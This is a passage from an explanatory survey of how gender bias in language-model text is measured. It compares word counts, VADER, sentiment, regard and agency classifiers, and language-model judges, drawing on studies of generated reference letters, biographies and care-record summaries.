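Human readers are slow and expensive, so researchers often check word counts against trained classifiers, which can score thousands of texts in minutes. A sentiment classifier labels the tone of a text. A regard classifier labels how good or bad the text makes a person look.

### Learned patterns instead of word ratings

VADER looks up a rating for each word and adjusts it by fixed rules. A trained classifier learns from texts that people have labelled, and it can use all the words of a text at once, as Yeganegi and colleagues explain. It often returns a probability for each label, such as 0.80 for positive, 0.15 for neutral and 0.05 for negative. The text gets the most probable label, so the evaluator doesn't have to choose a cut-off.

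In principle this helps with letter B. "He attacks hard problems and defeats them" is full of unpleasant words, but a classifier trained on enough similar praise could still label it positive. But the classifier's score is hard to explain. An evaluator who doubts a VADER score can list the words that produced it, whereas a classifier's score comes from millions of learned numbers.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation*, used both kinds of method on the same generated sentences. They had a commercial sentiment service from Google, a classifier based on the language model BERT, and a simple count of opinion words:

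score = positive words / (positive words + negative words)

The word count gives a sentence with no opinion words a score of 0.5. On a standard set of labelled sentences, the BERT classifier was right 92.7% of the time and the word count 69.6%. On 100 sentences generated by the language models under study, their correlations with human ratings were much closer, at 0.79 for BERT and 0.67 for the word count, with Google's classifier at 0.75. With so few sentences, each correlation has a margin of error of about 0.1. The classifiers probably do better on generated text too, but their lead may be small.

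### Tone and reputation

Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter*, introduced regard because a sentence can have a pleasant tone and still make someone look bad. They give these examples, in which XYZ stands for the person described:

| Sentence | Sentiment | Regard for XYZ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "XYZ was a pimp and her friend was happy." | Positive | Negative |
| "XYZ, known for his kindness, had passed away." | Negative | Positive |
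| "XYZ was very kind-hearted and was always helpful." | Positive | Positive |
| "XYZ was a major bully." | Negative | Negative |

Some sentences affect a person's reputation while having little tone. VADER and TextBlob, another rule-based program, both scored "XYZ worked as a pimp for 15 years" as neutral. The sentence has no emotional words, but it damages XYZ's reputation because of what people think of the job.

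Regard is closer than sentiment to what most people mean by bias. But like valence, it is a single scale from bad to good, so letters A and B would probably both get a positive label.

### How closely VADER follows regard

To compare the two concepts, Sheng and colleagues had GPT-2, a language model from 2019, complete phrases such as "The woman worked as" and "The man was known for". They used five phrases about occupations and five about respect, and wrote each one for six groups (women, men, Black people, white people, gay people and straight people). For each of the 60 prompts, they picked three completions that VADER scored as positive and three it scored as negative. They replaced the mention of the group with "XYZ" so that annotators would not react to it, and had three people label each text for sentiment and for regard. They kept the 302 of 360 texts whose majority label was positive,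 neutral or negative.

| Correlation between | Respect | Occupation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human sentiment labels and human regard labels | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| VADER and human sentiment labels | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| VADER and human regard labels | 0.69 | 0.54 |

If VADER's errors about tone are unrelated to regard, its correlation with regard (the third row) should be roughly the product of the correlations in the first two rows. That product is 0.74 for respect and 0.50 for occupation, not far from the observed values. In descriptions of respect, tone and regard are nearly the same, so VADER's correlation with regard falls short of 1 mostly because it misjudges tone, which a better sentiment classifier could fix. In descriptions of occupation, even a perfect measure of tone would have a correlation of only 0.70 with regard.

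Reference letters, like the descriptions of respect, consist mostly of adjectives and praise, so a good sentiment classifier may work almost as well on them as a regard classifier. Substituting one for the other requires more care with stories and biographies, because they describe people's occupations.

The 0.54 for occupations is probably too high because the sample left out every text that VADER scored as neutral, including any like the sentence about 15 years as a pimp. VADER and regard differ most on those neutral texts.

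Sheng and colleagues then trained a regard classifier, also based on BERT, on 212 of the labelled texts. It labelled 79% of the test set correctly, compared with 57% for VADER. But the test set had only 30 texts, so the classifier's lead was six or seven texts, and its true accuracy could be from about 62% to 90%. The figures were similar (81% and 63%) on another 60 texts used during development. The classifier is very likely better than VADER at this task, but all these texts are single sentences that GPT-2 generated from the same few prompts. Its accuracy on a full-page reference letter from a current model could be quite different.

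The direction of GPT-2's gender gap depended on the type of prompt. The classifier labeled more descriptions of men as negative after the phrases about respect, and more descriptions of women as negative after the phrases about occupations, where "prostitute" came up frequently. An evaluator who used only one set of phrases would have found a gap in only one direction.

### An apparent contradiction in BOLD

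Dhamala and colleagues applied both VADER and the regard classifier to texts from BOLD, a test they built from the openings of Wikipedia sentences. BOLD also covers professions, race, religion and politics, but it compares women and men using only sentences about actors. VADER classified a smaller share of texts as negative for women than for men (4.7% against 6.9%), while the regard classifier found that GPT-2's texts were more often negative about women (33.0% against 27.9%). VADER therefore seems to show a bias against men, and the regard classifier a bias against women.

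The two results don't cover the same texts, however. The VADER figures combine six sources (the original Wikipedia sentences and five sets of model completions), while the regard figures cover only GPT-2. Since all six sources start from the same prompts, averaging the six published regard figures gives a fairer comparison.

| Measure | Women, negative | Men, negative | Women, positive | Men, positive |
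| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VADER, all six sources | 4.7% | 6.9% | 17.8% | 17.0% |
| Regard, GPT-2 only | 33.0% | 27.9% | 18.6% | 21.8% |
| Regard, average of all six sources | 10.4% | 11.0% | 24.2% | 30.1% |

Most of the contradiction over negative texts disappears. Five of the six sources show more negative regard for men, and only GPT-2 shows more for women. The average gap over all six is in the same direction as VADER's but much smaller.

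The two methods disagree about positive texts. Positive regard was more common for men in all six sources, by an average of six percentage points, while VADER shows almost no difference. VADER also differs here from the valence ratings in the same study, which mostly favoured men. There are at least three possible reasons. VADER's cut-off of 0.5 may have led it to label mild praise as neutral. The regard classifier may count awards and leading roles as positive even when the text describes them without emotional words. Its results may also be affected by words like "she" and "actress", since Dhamala and colleagues masked only the names.

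The published results can't settle this, because crowd workers checked the sentiment labels but not the regard labels. Checking the regard labels would have been especially useful for GPT-2, because the classifier labelled about 30% of its texts negative, compared with 3% to 11% for every other source. GPT-2 may have written more negative texts, but the difference is large enough to justify reading some of them to check the labels.

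The check on sentiment covered 1,960 texts, each labelled by at least three crowd workers. VADER's labels had a 0.52 correlation with theirs. Neutral texts account for much of its 81% overall accuracy. When VADER labelled a text negative, the crowd workers agreed only 46% of the time. At that rate, roughly three in every hundred texts would be wrongly labelled negative, which is more than the 2.2-point gender gap. The gap may be real, but a moderate difference in error rates between texts about actors and actresses would be enough to produce it.

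In the same study, simple word counting did far better at labelling texts by gender. Dhamala and colleagues counted male words such as "he" and "man" and female words such as "she" and "woman", and labelled each text by whichever was more frequent. For 1,020 texts about professions, these labels correlated at 0.88 with crowd workers' judgments of gender. Two methods based on word vectors reached 0.91 and 0.92. Counting works well for gender because English marks it with a small set of words that mean little else, whereas no such set exists for tone or competence.

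### Classifiers with a gender bias of their own

A classifier trained on human text may give different scores to sentences that differ only in the gender of the person mentioned. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018), in *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*, tested for this with pairs such as "The conversation with my mom was heartbreaking" and the same sentence with "dad". They gave the sentences to 219 systems from a research competition, without telling the teams beforehand what the sentences were for.

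Thirty-six of the systems scored valence on a scale from 0 to 1. Of these, 22 gave significantly higher scores to the sentences about women, nine gave significantly higher scores to those about men, and five showed no significant difference. Systems that measured fear tended to give higher scores to the sentences about men. The average differences were at most 0.03, although the scores for a single pair of sentences could differ by as much as 0.34.

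Most of the systems without a significant gender difference also performed poorly at the task, so choosing an accurate classifier does not protect against bias. Kiritchenko and Mohammad's baseline used only the words in the labelled tweets, and it was slightly biased too, which suggests that some of the bias came from the tweets.

A difference of 0.03 is small for one sentence, but it doesn't average out over thousands of letters, and the gender gaps that evaluators report are often no larger.

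Kraft, Zorn and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Gender Bias in German Language Generation*, found and corrected a bias of this kind in their own regard classifier. They had trained it on German sentences that began with "The person", but some of the endings contained gendered words, such as the word for a female account manager. When they scored identical sentences beginning with "The woman" and "The man", the labels differed significantly. They then gave every training sentence a female or male subject, in roughly equal numbers, and retrained the classifier, after which the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.59).

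Most evaluators use a classifier someone else trained, so they need other remedies. One is to mask names, pronouns and words like "daughter" before scoring, which can be done with any classifier. But most classifiers weren't trained on text full of placeholders, so masking may make them less accurate.

As another remedy, Yeganegi and colleagues propose averaging the three scores in their index: the text as written, with the genders swapped, and with neutral words. Suppose a classifier adds 0.06 to any text about a woman. Anna's letter gets the extra 0.06 as written, and James's letter gets it when swapped, so both averages rise by 0.02 and the comparison is fair again. By default the three versions count equally, so two letters that are identical apart from their gendered words get the same average, whatever form the classifier's bias takes. The swaps don't change people's names, so the evaluator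 has to mask those separately.

Five sentiment tools gave very different results on posts about the 2023 earthquake in Morocco, but none had a drastic gender bias. On those posts, the choice of tool would matter more than any tool's gender bias.

Classifiers can also be less accurate on text written by one gender. *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues, 2026) tested 414 combinations of models and emotion categories on more than a million posts whose writers had labelled their own emotions. Error rates were consistently higher for posts by men, including when the classifier was a large language model. This shouldn't affect letters about Anna and James if the same model writes both in the same voice. It could affect cover letters or personal statements, where the model writes as a woman or as a man.

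### Word counts as a second opinion

Huang and colleagues included the opinion-word count despite its lower accuracy because its word list contains no gendered words. "She" and "he" can't change the score, whereas a trained classifier might have learned to associate them with sentiment. They also wanted scorers other than Google's because they had used labels from Google's service in one step of reducing sentiment bias in their language models, so testing the models only with that service would not have been an independent check.

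A word count is a crude measure, but it is useful for checking a trained classifier. If both find the same gender gap, the classifier's own bias is unlikely to be the whole explanation. If only the classifier finds a gap, it may be biased, or it may have detected praise that the word list misses. Scoring the same texts with the genders swapped can help distinguish these two cases, because a classifier that responds only to meaning should give both versions the same score.

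Huang and colleagues also avoid choosing a cut-off for "positive" by comparing all the scores at once, with a measure called the Wasserstein-1 distance. For two groups of equal size, the calculation is short:

1. Sort the scores in each group from lowest to highest.
2. Pair the lowest with the lowest, the second lowest with the second lowest, and so on.
3. Average the absolute differences between the paired scores.

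In the invented example with five sentences about women and five about men, the average scores differed by 0.02, and which gender the model seemed to favour depended on the cut-off. The paired differences are 0.20, 0.18, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10, so the distance, which is their average, is about 0.18. This correctly shows that the two sets of scores are spread differently.

The distance has no direction, so it can't show which gender gets the better scores. It is also above zero whenever the scores differ at all, even by chance. Like a gap in word counts, it needs to be compared with the distance between two batches of letters about Anna.

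### Care records for 617 older people

*Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) is the best recent example of applying classifiers and word counts to the same texts. Rickman took short descriptions of older people's care needs, which social workers in a London local authority had written in their work, and tested whether language models would summarize them differently for women and men.

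Rickman used Llama 3 to make a copy of each record with the gender swapped. She left out records that mentioned domestic violence or sex-specific conditions, such as a history of mastectomy, because a swap would change their meaning. A program checked that both records in each pair had the same number of sentences and, apart from gendered words, the same number of words in each sentence. This left 617 pairs. Four models, Llama 3 and Google's Gemma from 2024 and BART and T5 from 2019, summarized every record at six length limits, which produced 29,616 summaries.

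Before scoring any summaries, Rickman tested three classifiers on the original pairs, where any difference had to come from the classifier. The three were Sheng's regard classifier, SiEBERT, which labels sentences as positive or negative, and a popular sentiment model based on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. According to Rickman's working paper from March 2025, the DistilBERT model gave the two versions clearly different scores, with effect sizes of 0.33 and 0.39. The effect sizes for regard were below 0.02, and neither regard nor SiEBERT showed a significant difference. Rickman dropped the DistilBERT model, because its bias would otherwise have looked like bias in all four summarizers.

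The table gives the results for the two remaining classifiers and the word counts. Positive numbers mean that women's summaries had more positive scores, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Regard gap | SiEBERT gap | Words with a significant gender difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BART | −0.004 (not significant) | 0.009 | 21 |
| T5 | −0.005 | −0.010 | 2 |
| Gemma | 0.007 | 0.042 | 34 |
| Llama 3 | −0.002 (not significant) | −0.006 (not significant) | 0 |

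All the methods indicate that Llama 3 treated the two versions alike and that Gemma did not. For BART, the two classifiers gave gender gaps in opposite directions. Their scores had a correlation of 0.09 over all the summaries, so they were measuring almost unrelated things. Longer summaries scored as more positive on regard and more negative on SiEBERT, and for both classifiers the difference between the shortest and longest settings was larger than any gender gap in the table.

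Some of this disagreement is reasonable. "She needs help to wash" is unhappy news but doesn't reflect badly on her character, so sentiment and regard should differ. But a correlation this low suggests that neither classifier suits care records. SiEBERT was trained on reviews and social media posts, and the regard classifier on sentences generated by GPT-2.

A positive score is also easy to mistake for a bias in women's favour. Gemma's summaries were more positive about women, but the word counts suggest that this was because they said less about what was wrong. Councils allocate care according to need, so such omissions could put women at a disadvantage. Rickman counted words on four themes, using lists that Llama 3 and Gemma had drawn from the original records and Rickman had cleaned by hand.

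| Theme in Gemma's summaries | Women | Men | Difference for men |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 | +4.7% |
| Mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 | +8.1% |
| Physical appearance | 1,832 | 2,014 | +9.9% |
| Subjective language | 22,143 | 22,153 | 0.0% |

Counts of single words made the pattern clearer. Gemma used "disabled" 18 times for men and once for women, "unable" 373 times against 276, and "complex" 167 times against 105. "Despite" was more common for women (753 against 478), often in sentences about how well a woman managed despite her impairments. The largest difference was in the word "text", which Gemma used 5,042 times for women and 2,726 times for men. It more often began a woman's summary by describing the document ("The text describes...") and a man's by describing the man. Rickman found this difference by comparing every word in the summaries, since no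 dictionary of warmth or competence would include "text".

Reading pairs of summaries revealed differences that the scores and counts had missed. In one pair, a man went to hospital after a fall and was treated for "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19". The summary for the otherwise identical woman mentioned only "subsequent health complications". Rickman also searched all the summaries for diagnoses the models had invented and found just 18, so the difference comes from details that Gemma left out for women.

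The study's tests on themes compare raw totals and treat every word as independent, although each record produced six summaries per gender, so their p-values are too small. Unequal summary lengths could also affect raw totals, though the nearly equal counts for subjective language suggest that they didn't matter much. Llama 3 had cleaned and swapped the records it later summarized, which may have made its task easier. The models were small and date from 2024, so the result doesn't show how Gemma or Llama models behave now. The method is still worth copying, especially testing each classifier on texts that differ only in gender.

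### When positive regard comes from a stereotype

In Rickman's study, positive scores coincided with missing information about women. Positive scores can also come from praise that fits a stereotype. Such praise is benevolent sexism, and it makes a word misleading even when the word is counted correctly. Kraft and colleagues found positive scores of this kind when they used their corrected classifier on German sentences generated by GPT-3 and a German version of GPT-2.

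Both models generated sentences with more positive regard for women, though the difference was statistically significant only for the German GPT-2. This puzzled Kraft and colleagues, because earlier research on GPT-3 had found many unflattering stereotypes about women. They read the sentences and made keyword lists for caregiving, sexualization, and violence or crime. They removed false matches by hand, such as "Baby" in "Babylon".

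| Share of descriptions on the theme | German GPT-2, women | German GPT-2, men | GPT-3, women | GPT-3, men |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Caregiving, among positive descriptions | 12% | 7% | 17% | 5% |
| Sexualization, among negative descriptions | 10% | 3% | 6% | 3% |
| Violence or crime, among negative descriptions | 5% | 25% | 5% | 13% |

The classifier labelled 80% to 90% of the caregiving descriptions positive. These labels are correct by the definition of regard, since people think well of someone who looks after others. But a model that keeps describing women as carers will get a better regard score for women because of the stereotype. The pattern was stronger in English, where caregiving made up 23% of GPT-2's positive descriptions of women and 6% of those of men.

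Even so, most of the positive descriptions of women had nothing to do with caregiving, so that stereotype explains only part of women's higher scores. Men's scores were low partly because many descriptions portrayed them as criminals, which is also an unfair stereotype. Kraft and colleagues suggest that the phrase "the man" may have caused some of these descriptions, because it is common in crime reports.

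They conclude that regard should not be the only measure of gender bias. Dictionaries can supply some of the missing information. An evaluator could use them to count how many sentences with positive regard contain words for ability and how many contain words for kindness, separately for women and men. For letters A and B, these counts would show the difference between the two kinds of praise, which the regard label hides.

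### Current use

Researchers still use both methods. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) measures the sentiment of model outputs with a trained classifier and repeats the analysis with VADER. The scores change slightly, but the ranking of the models stays broadly the same. This suggests that either method could be used to rank models, but two methods can produce similar rankings and still give different sizes or directions for one model's gender gap.

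*How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (2026) uses both the regard classifier and VADER. For each, it averages the absolute differences between men and women in the shares of positive, neutral and negative texts. A model that favours women therefore gets the same summary score as one that favours men by the same amount, so the separate signed differences need reporting too.

*Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) uses only the probability of negative regard and subtracts the score of a Wikipedia reference text. The subtraction avoids penalizing the model for a grim historical subject, but it also makes human writing the baseline, including any bias in the Wikipedia text.

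All three are research papers, not developers' reports on their own models, so they aren't evidence that AI companies rely on these scores when they release a model.

Labels such as positive and negative are also less useful for current models than they were for GPT-2, which readily described people as pimps and prostitutes. A current model asked for a reference letter will praise almost anyone. If a classifier labels 98% of the sentences positive for both women and men, its labels will show almost no gender gap, however different the praise is.

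## Comparing the counts with agency classifiers and language-model judges

When nearly every sentence in a reference letter is positive, a useful measure has to distinguish kinds of praise. An agency classifier labels each sentence as agentic or communal. A language-model judge is a general-purpose language model that rates a text against written criteria. Both use context that a word count ignores, so they could in principle treat "never arrogant" as praise.

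### The athlete and the dance teacher

*White Men Lead, Black Women Help?* (Wan and Chang, 2024) gives an example in which word counting finds no difference between generated biographies of a male and a female athlete. The man completes marathons, triathlons and obstacle races, "striving for personal improvement". The woman loves sharing dance with her students and enjoys "helping others discover their own passion for movement". The paper's word lists matched no words in either text, and a sentiment classifier labelled both positive, but its agency classifier labelled the man's text agentic and the woman's communal.

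The zero counts depend on the word lists as well as the method. The woman's biography contains "sharing", "love" and "helping", which a longer communal list could easily include. The man's zero is harder to fix, because finishing a triathlon takes drive, but no list of character traits contains "triathlon". The most striking difference is that the model turned a female athlete into a dance teacher, which neither an agency score nor a word count would show directly.

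### Four methods on 373 sentences

Wan and Chang also compared four methods on 199 agentic and 174 communal sentences, because one example can't show how often each method fails. The table adds a trivial method that labels every sentence agentic.

| Method | Correct | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Word matching | 174 | 46.65% |
| Sentiment classifier | 195 | 52.28% |
| Label everything agentic | 199 | 53.35% |
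| Agency classifier from the 2023 letter study | 248 | 66.49% |
| New agency classifier | 342 | 91.69% |

Word matching got 174 sentences right (46.65%), exactly the number of communal sentences. A program that labelled every sentence communal would get the same accuracy and the F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) that Wan and Chang published for word matching. So the 46.65% almost certainly comes from a default label. The appendix doesn't explain how they scored sentences without a match, but word matching seems to have labelled a sentence communal whenever its agentic words didn't outnumber its communal ones.

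Even with that default, a working list should have found more agentic than communal words in at least a few of the 199 agentic sentences. Perhaps the lists contained "lead", the sentences used "led", and the program didn't lemmatize them. Whatever the cause, the result is weak evidence of how well a good dictionary would do. A fairer test would leave sentences without matches unscored, then report how many sentences the list covers and how accurate it is on those.

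The 91.69% has the opposite problem, because the test favoured the new classifier. Wan and Chang had GPT-3.5 rewrite each of a set of sentences from Wikipedia biographies twice, once to sound more achievement-oriented and once more social or service-oriented. Two people checked the labels, and Wan and Chang removed the ambiguous cases, leaving 3,724 sentences. They trained the classifier on 80% of these and tested it on 10%.

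The classifier may therefore have learned how GPT-3.5 writes when asked to sound communal. Real letters contain mixed sentences, such as "She led the team with great kindness", which the dataset was built to exclude. The 2023 classifier wasn't trained on these rewrites, so some of the 25-point difference between the two classifiers may come from a test that favours the new one. The new classifier is probably better than word matching at labelling single sentences, but its accuracy on a real letter could be well below 92%.

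Each biography sentence in the dataset appears in both an agentic and a communal version, so "he" and "she" should each be about equally common under both labels. This helps when measuring gender bias, because the sentences gave the classifier little basis for associating "he" with the agentic label, though the BERT model it started from may already have had that association.

### Sentences that are neither

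The annotators could choose "neutral", but the final dataset has only two labels. The classifier must therefore label neutral sentences such as "I have known her since 2019" as agentic or communal, and a reference letter has many of them.

If a classifier labels neutral sentences communal, a difference in the number of neutral sentences can create a gender gap. Suppose letters for men and women each have six agentic and six communal sentences, but men's letters have four neutral sentences and women's have eight. If the classifier labels every neutral sentence communal, the agentic share is 6/16 = 37.5% for men and 6/20 = 30% for women. The 7.5-point gap comes entirely from the mislabeled neutral sentences.

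That is larger than any overall gender gap Wan and Chang found with their standard prompts, which don't ask the model to avoid bias. Their benchmark, Language Agency Bias Evaluation, has 5,400 prompts for biographies, professor reviews and reference letters, each stating the person's gender and race. The table gives the agentic share for men minus the share for women, in percentage points.

| Text | Comparison texts | ChatGPT | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
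| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biographies | 5.1 | 4.2 | 5.4 | 4.3 |
| Professor reviews | 0.9 | 3.3 | 4.1 | 5.8 |
| Reference letters | 2.3 | 4.7 | 5.4 | 4.7 |

The published gaps are about twice these figures because Wan and Chang subtract the communal share from the agentic share before comparing the genders. With only two labels, a one-point rise in the agentic share is also a one-point fall in the communal share, so the difference changes by two points. Their main bias score is the variance of this difference between groups. For two groups with a gap of d, the variance is d²/2, so ChatGPT's published gap of 9.33 for letters becomes about 43.5. A model with twice the gap gets four times the score, and the score doesn't show which gender the model favours.

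Wan and Chang conclude that language models show more gender bias than human writers, but only the professor reviews clearly support this. For biographies, two of the three models had smaller gaps than the human texts. For letters, Wan and Chang found no large public collection written by people, so their comparison texts were letters that language models had written from detailed biographies in the 2023 study.

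The direction of the gap is much more consistent than its size. Men had a higher agentic share than women in all 36 comparisons, which covered three models, three kinds of text and four racial groups. Chance can't explain that, but the classifier could produce the same pattern if it reacts to the words "he" and "she", so an evaluator should also score the texts with the genders swapped.

Wan and Chang also use the classifier to reduce bias, by finding communal sentences and having a model rewrite them as more agentic. If the same classifier is then used to measure bias in the result, the score will almost certainly improve. A hiring committee might still prefer the original letter, since the rewrite may have removed true and useful descriptions of the candidate's warmth.

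An agency classifier can also be trained on texts that people have rated. Nikadon, Suitner and colleagues (2025) built *BERTAgent* this way because word counts mishandle negation and words with several senses. The tool also measures the strength and direction of agency, and they report that it has better convergent and discriminant validity than earlier tools. For reference letters, it is a more promising starting point than a classifier trained on GPT-3.5's rewrites, but an evaluator would still need to check it on some letters.

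### Warmth and competence in 1,633 posts

A test on sentences that people wrote gives much lower scores. Ayesh and colleagues had four to seven people rate how trustworthy, sociable and competent each of their 1,633 social media posts made its target (such as Hillary Clinton) look, on a scale from −3 to 3. They then gave the same task to six language models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, and to BERTweet, a small model they trained on part of the data.

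| | Trust | Sociability | Competence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement between people (Krippendorff's alpha) | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Best model, exact score | 43% | 46% | 36% |
| Best model, within one point | 91% | 92% | 86% |
| Best model, low, neutral or high | 86% | 83% | 74% |
| Correlation with sentiment | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.61 |

No model reached 50% on the exact score, but that standard is strict. All the raters of a post gave the same score in only 3% of cases, so even a very good reader would often miss the average by a point. The figures for scores within one point overstate how well the models do, since always giving the most common score would land within one point 58% to 67% of the time. The three-way labels are the most informative, and they suggest that the best models usually identify correctly whether a post makes someone look trustworthy or sociable, but do worse on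 competence.

That order is a problem for studies of gender bias, which often focus on competence. People also agree least about competence, so better models may not fix the problem.

Newer or larger models were not always better judges. BERTweet beat all six language models on the three-way competence labels, and GPT-4o did better than GPT-5.2 on trust. Adding sample ratings to the prompt often lowered accuracy; GPT-4o's fell from 86% to 77% on the three-way trust labels. In 102 errors that Ayesh and colleagues examined, models given sample ratings often chose "neutral" or took sarcasm literally. An evaluator should therefore compare several prompts against human ratings before choosing one.

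### Telling warmth from pleasantness

The last row of the table shows how hard it is to separate warmth from general pleasantness. People assigned the sentiment labels, so a poor classifier can't explain the result. Sentiment accounts for about 53% of the variation in the posts' sociability ranks (0.73 squared) and about 37% of the variation in their competence ranks.

Sentiment correlates strongly with competence as well as warmth, so it doesn't measure warmth alone. Some of the difference between the two correlations, 0.73 and 0.61, comes from the noisier competence ratings. Correcting for this noise, using the correlation between random halves of the raters, gives about 0.81 and 0.72. Sentiment is a little closer to sociability than to competence, but it mostly reflects whether the writer likes the person.

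A judge could therefore do well on this dataset by rating tone and calling it warmth. The informative cases are the 159 pairs in which the ratings for trust, sociability and competence had different signs. One post calls Clinton a liar and a cheat, and raters gave her −3 for trust and sociability but +1 for competence. A tone score would put her low on all three. These pairs are 10% of the data, but "likeable and incompetent" and "capable and cold" are the combinations that make up gender stereotypes. Anyone choosing a judge should check its accuracy on such pairs separately.

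The posts are a poor match for reference letters. Nearly two thirds are about Clinton or Donald Trump, only 313 are about women as a group, and about 60% make the target look untrustworthy or unsociable. Letters are almost entirely favourable, so their tone varies much less and can't produce such strong correlations. A judge might therefore separate warmth from competence more easily in letters, or it might have trouble with the finer differences. Neither the posts nor the bedtime stories show which is more likely, and on the stories the judge agreed with readers far less than readers agreed with each other.

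### Testing a judge for reactions to gender words

A judge might rate a letter as warmer because it says "she". The clearest way to find out is to exchange the gender cues and ask again. Suppose a judge compares a letter written for James with one written for Anna, and a positive score means that James's letter is more agentic. Call the difference due to the content c and the judge's reaction to the gender words g:

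score as written = c + g

score with names and pronouns exchanged = c − g

The average of the two scores is c, the part due to content, and half their difference is g, the part due to the gender words. If the judge gives 0.9 to the letters as written and 0.3 after the gender words are exchanged, c is 0.6 and g is 0.3. This assumes that the effect of the gender words simply adds to that of the content, and that the exchange leaves no other clues to gender.

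In *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text*, Pauli, Barrett and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models to write short persuasive messages to a female or male recipient, such as a coworker or sibling, and political arguments for a female or male audience. GPT-4o compared the two texts in each pair on 19 qualities, scoring each from −3 to 3. Texts for women were generally more communal, polite and emotional, and texts for men more agentic and direct.

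To check the judge, GPT-4o, they took the texts from one model, Llama 3.3, replaced words like "man" and "woman" with neutral words, and ran the comparison again. They then correlated the 19 average differences from before and after the replacement. They also correlated the differences found with GPT-4o with those found using a judge from another company, Qwen2.5-72B.

| Change | Correlation, messages | Correlation, arguments |
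| --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral words instead of gendered ones | 0.991 | 0.987 |
| Qwen2.5-72B as the judge | 0.852 | 0.814 |

The result for messages was almost bound to be high, because only 11% of the messages to women and 13% of those to men contained a gendered word, so removing those words left most of the texts unchanged. The arguments are a real test, since 98% of those for women and 73% of those for men had such words. But they also contained other clues to the intended audience. An argument against a carbon tax mentioned single mothers in the version for women and "male-dominated industries" in the version for men, so removing the obvious gender words may not hide whom an argument was written for.

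A rank correlation can also miss effects of gender words. Suppose the average differences on four qualities were −0.8, −0.4, 0.2 and 0.6, and replacing the gender words with neutral ones halved them to −0.4, −0.2, 0.1 and 0.3. Half of each difference would have come from the gender words, yet the rank correlation between the two sets would still be 1. Evaluators should report how much the differences shrink as well as whether they keep their order.

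Switching to a different judge model is a good way to check for one model's quirks, but two models trained on much the same text may share a stereotype. The correlations are also between averages over about 150 pairs, so they don't show that the two judges would agree on any single pair.

The order of the texts can affect a judge too. Pauli and colleagues scored every pair in both orders and combined the results:

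score = (score in the first order − score in the second order) / 2

Suppose the true difference is 1 and the judge adds 0.5 to whichever text comes first. The judge then gives 1.5 in one order and −0.5 in the other, and the formula returns the true difference of 1. In their data, the scores were consistent between the two orders 75% of the time for messages and 81% for arguments, so using only one order would have been risky.

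The judge's instructions were to avoid a score of zero where possible and to choose a text even if the difference was minor. This makes small differences easier to detect, but it also pushes the judge to choose when there is little evidence of a difference. A slightly biased judge could then choose the stereotyped answer each time. To test for this, the evaluator can give the judge two copies of one letter that differ only in the names and pronouns. Over many letters, an unbiased judge's average score should be zero.

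Human raters broadly confirmed the judge's findings. They more often picked the text for a woman as warmer and the text for a man as more practical, though they agreed little with each other on individual pairs, with an alpha as low as 0.09. Simple word counts also gave some support. In the arguments, "family" and "understand" were more common for women, and "freedom" and "lead" were more common for men. But "empower" appeared 35 times for women and four times for men, and those uses would count against the judge's finding if an agency dictionary included the word.

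### Different measures, different rankings

A company comparing models may care more about which model has the smallest gap than about the size of any one model's gap. In the Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index, two ways of scoring sentiment ranked models in much the same order, but methods that differ more can give very different rankings.

In *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?*, Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues (2025) ranked five models for bias in three ways. The first used multiple-choice questions designed to elicit stereotyped answers. In the second, a judge rated replies to loaded questions such as "Why do women tend to be too dramatic?" The third compared the sentiment of texts about women and men. For gender, Google's flan-t5-xl ranked best of the five on the judge's ratings and worst on sentiment.

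The judge's ratings were sometimes hard to defend. Asked why men are obsessed with sports, flan-t5-xl answered "They are competitive", and the judge gave this 7 out of 10, which counted as unbiased. A Llama model gave historical, social and psychological reasons and got 5, which counted as biased. Berrayana and colleagues suggest that the word "obsession", which the Llama model had repeated from the question, lowered the score. The judge, Llama 3.1 70B, was also one of the five models ranked.

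Some of the disagreement is legitimate because the three methods used different prompts. A model can politely reject a loaded question and still write gloomier stories about women than about men. The study shows that the choice of method can matter, but it covered only five models and did not compare the rankings statistically, so it can't show how often the choice matters.

In *Decoding Biases*, Kumar, Sahay and colleagues (2024) gave six models pairs of provocative statements that differed only in gender, then compared automated measures and human judgments of the same replies. The table gives the average gaps in VADER's sentiment score and GPT-4o's bias rating, and the share of pairs in which people thought the two replies conveyed different ideas.

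| Model | VADER gap | Judge gap | Different according to people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.202 | 0.69 | 26.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.183 | 0.67 | 15.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.216 | 0.67 | 9.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.246 | 0.593 | 9.3% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.165 | 0.559 | 9.1% |
| GPT-4 | 0.203 | 0.517 | 5.1% |

The judge ranked the models in the same order as people did, apart from a tie. VADER's ranking had almost no relation to the human one, with a rank correlation of −0.09. GPT-4 had the smallest gap according to people and the judge, but the third largest according to VADER. In one pair of replies, Llama 2 7B objected to the claim that boys are naturally more inclined towards science, but went along with the same claim about girls and offered supporting phrases. VADER scored the two replies almost identically because both were cheerful.

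This is good evidence that a judge can detect a difference in content that a tone score misses. The perfect order is weaker evidence than it looks because people read only about 100 pairs per model. The three models between 9.1% and 9.6% differ by less than one pair, so their order is arbitrary. Kumar and colleagues also chose pairs on which VADER and the judge disagreed, so a random sample of letters could give a different result. The readers agreed with each other only slightly, and neither study tested a dictionary of agency or warmth.

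### Choosing a method

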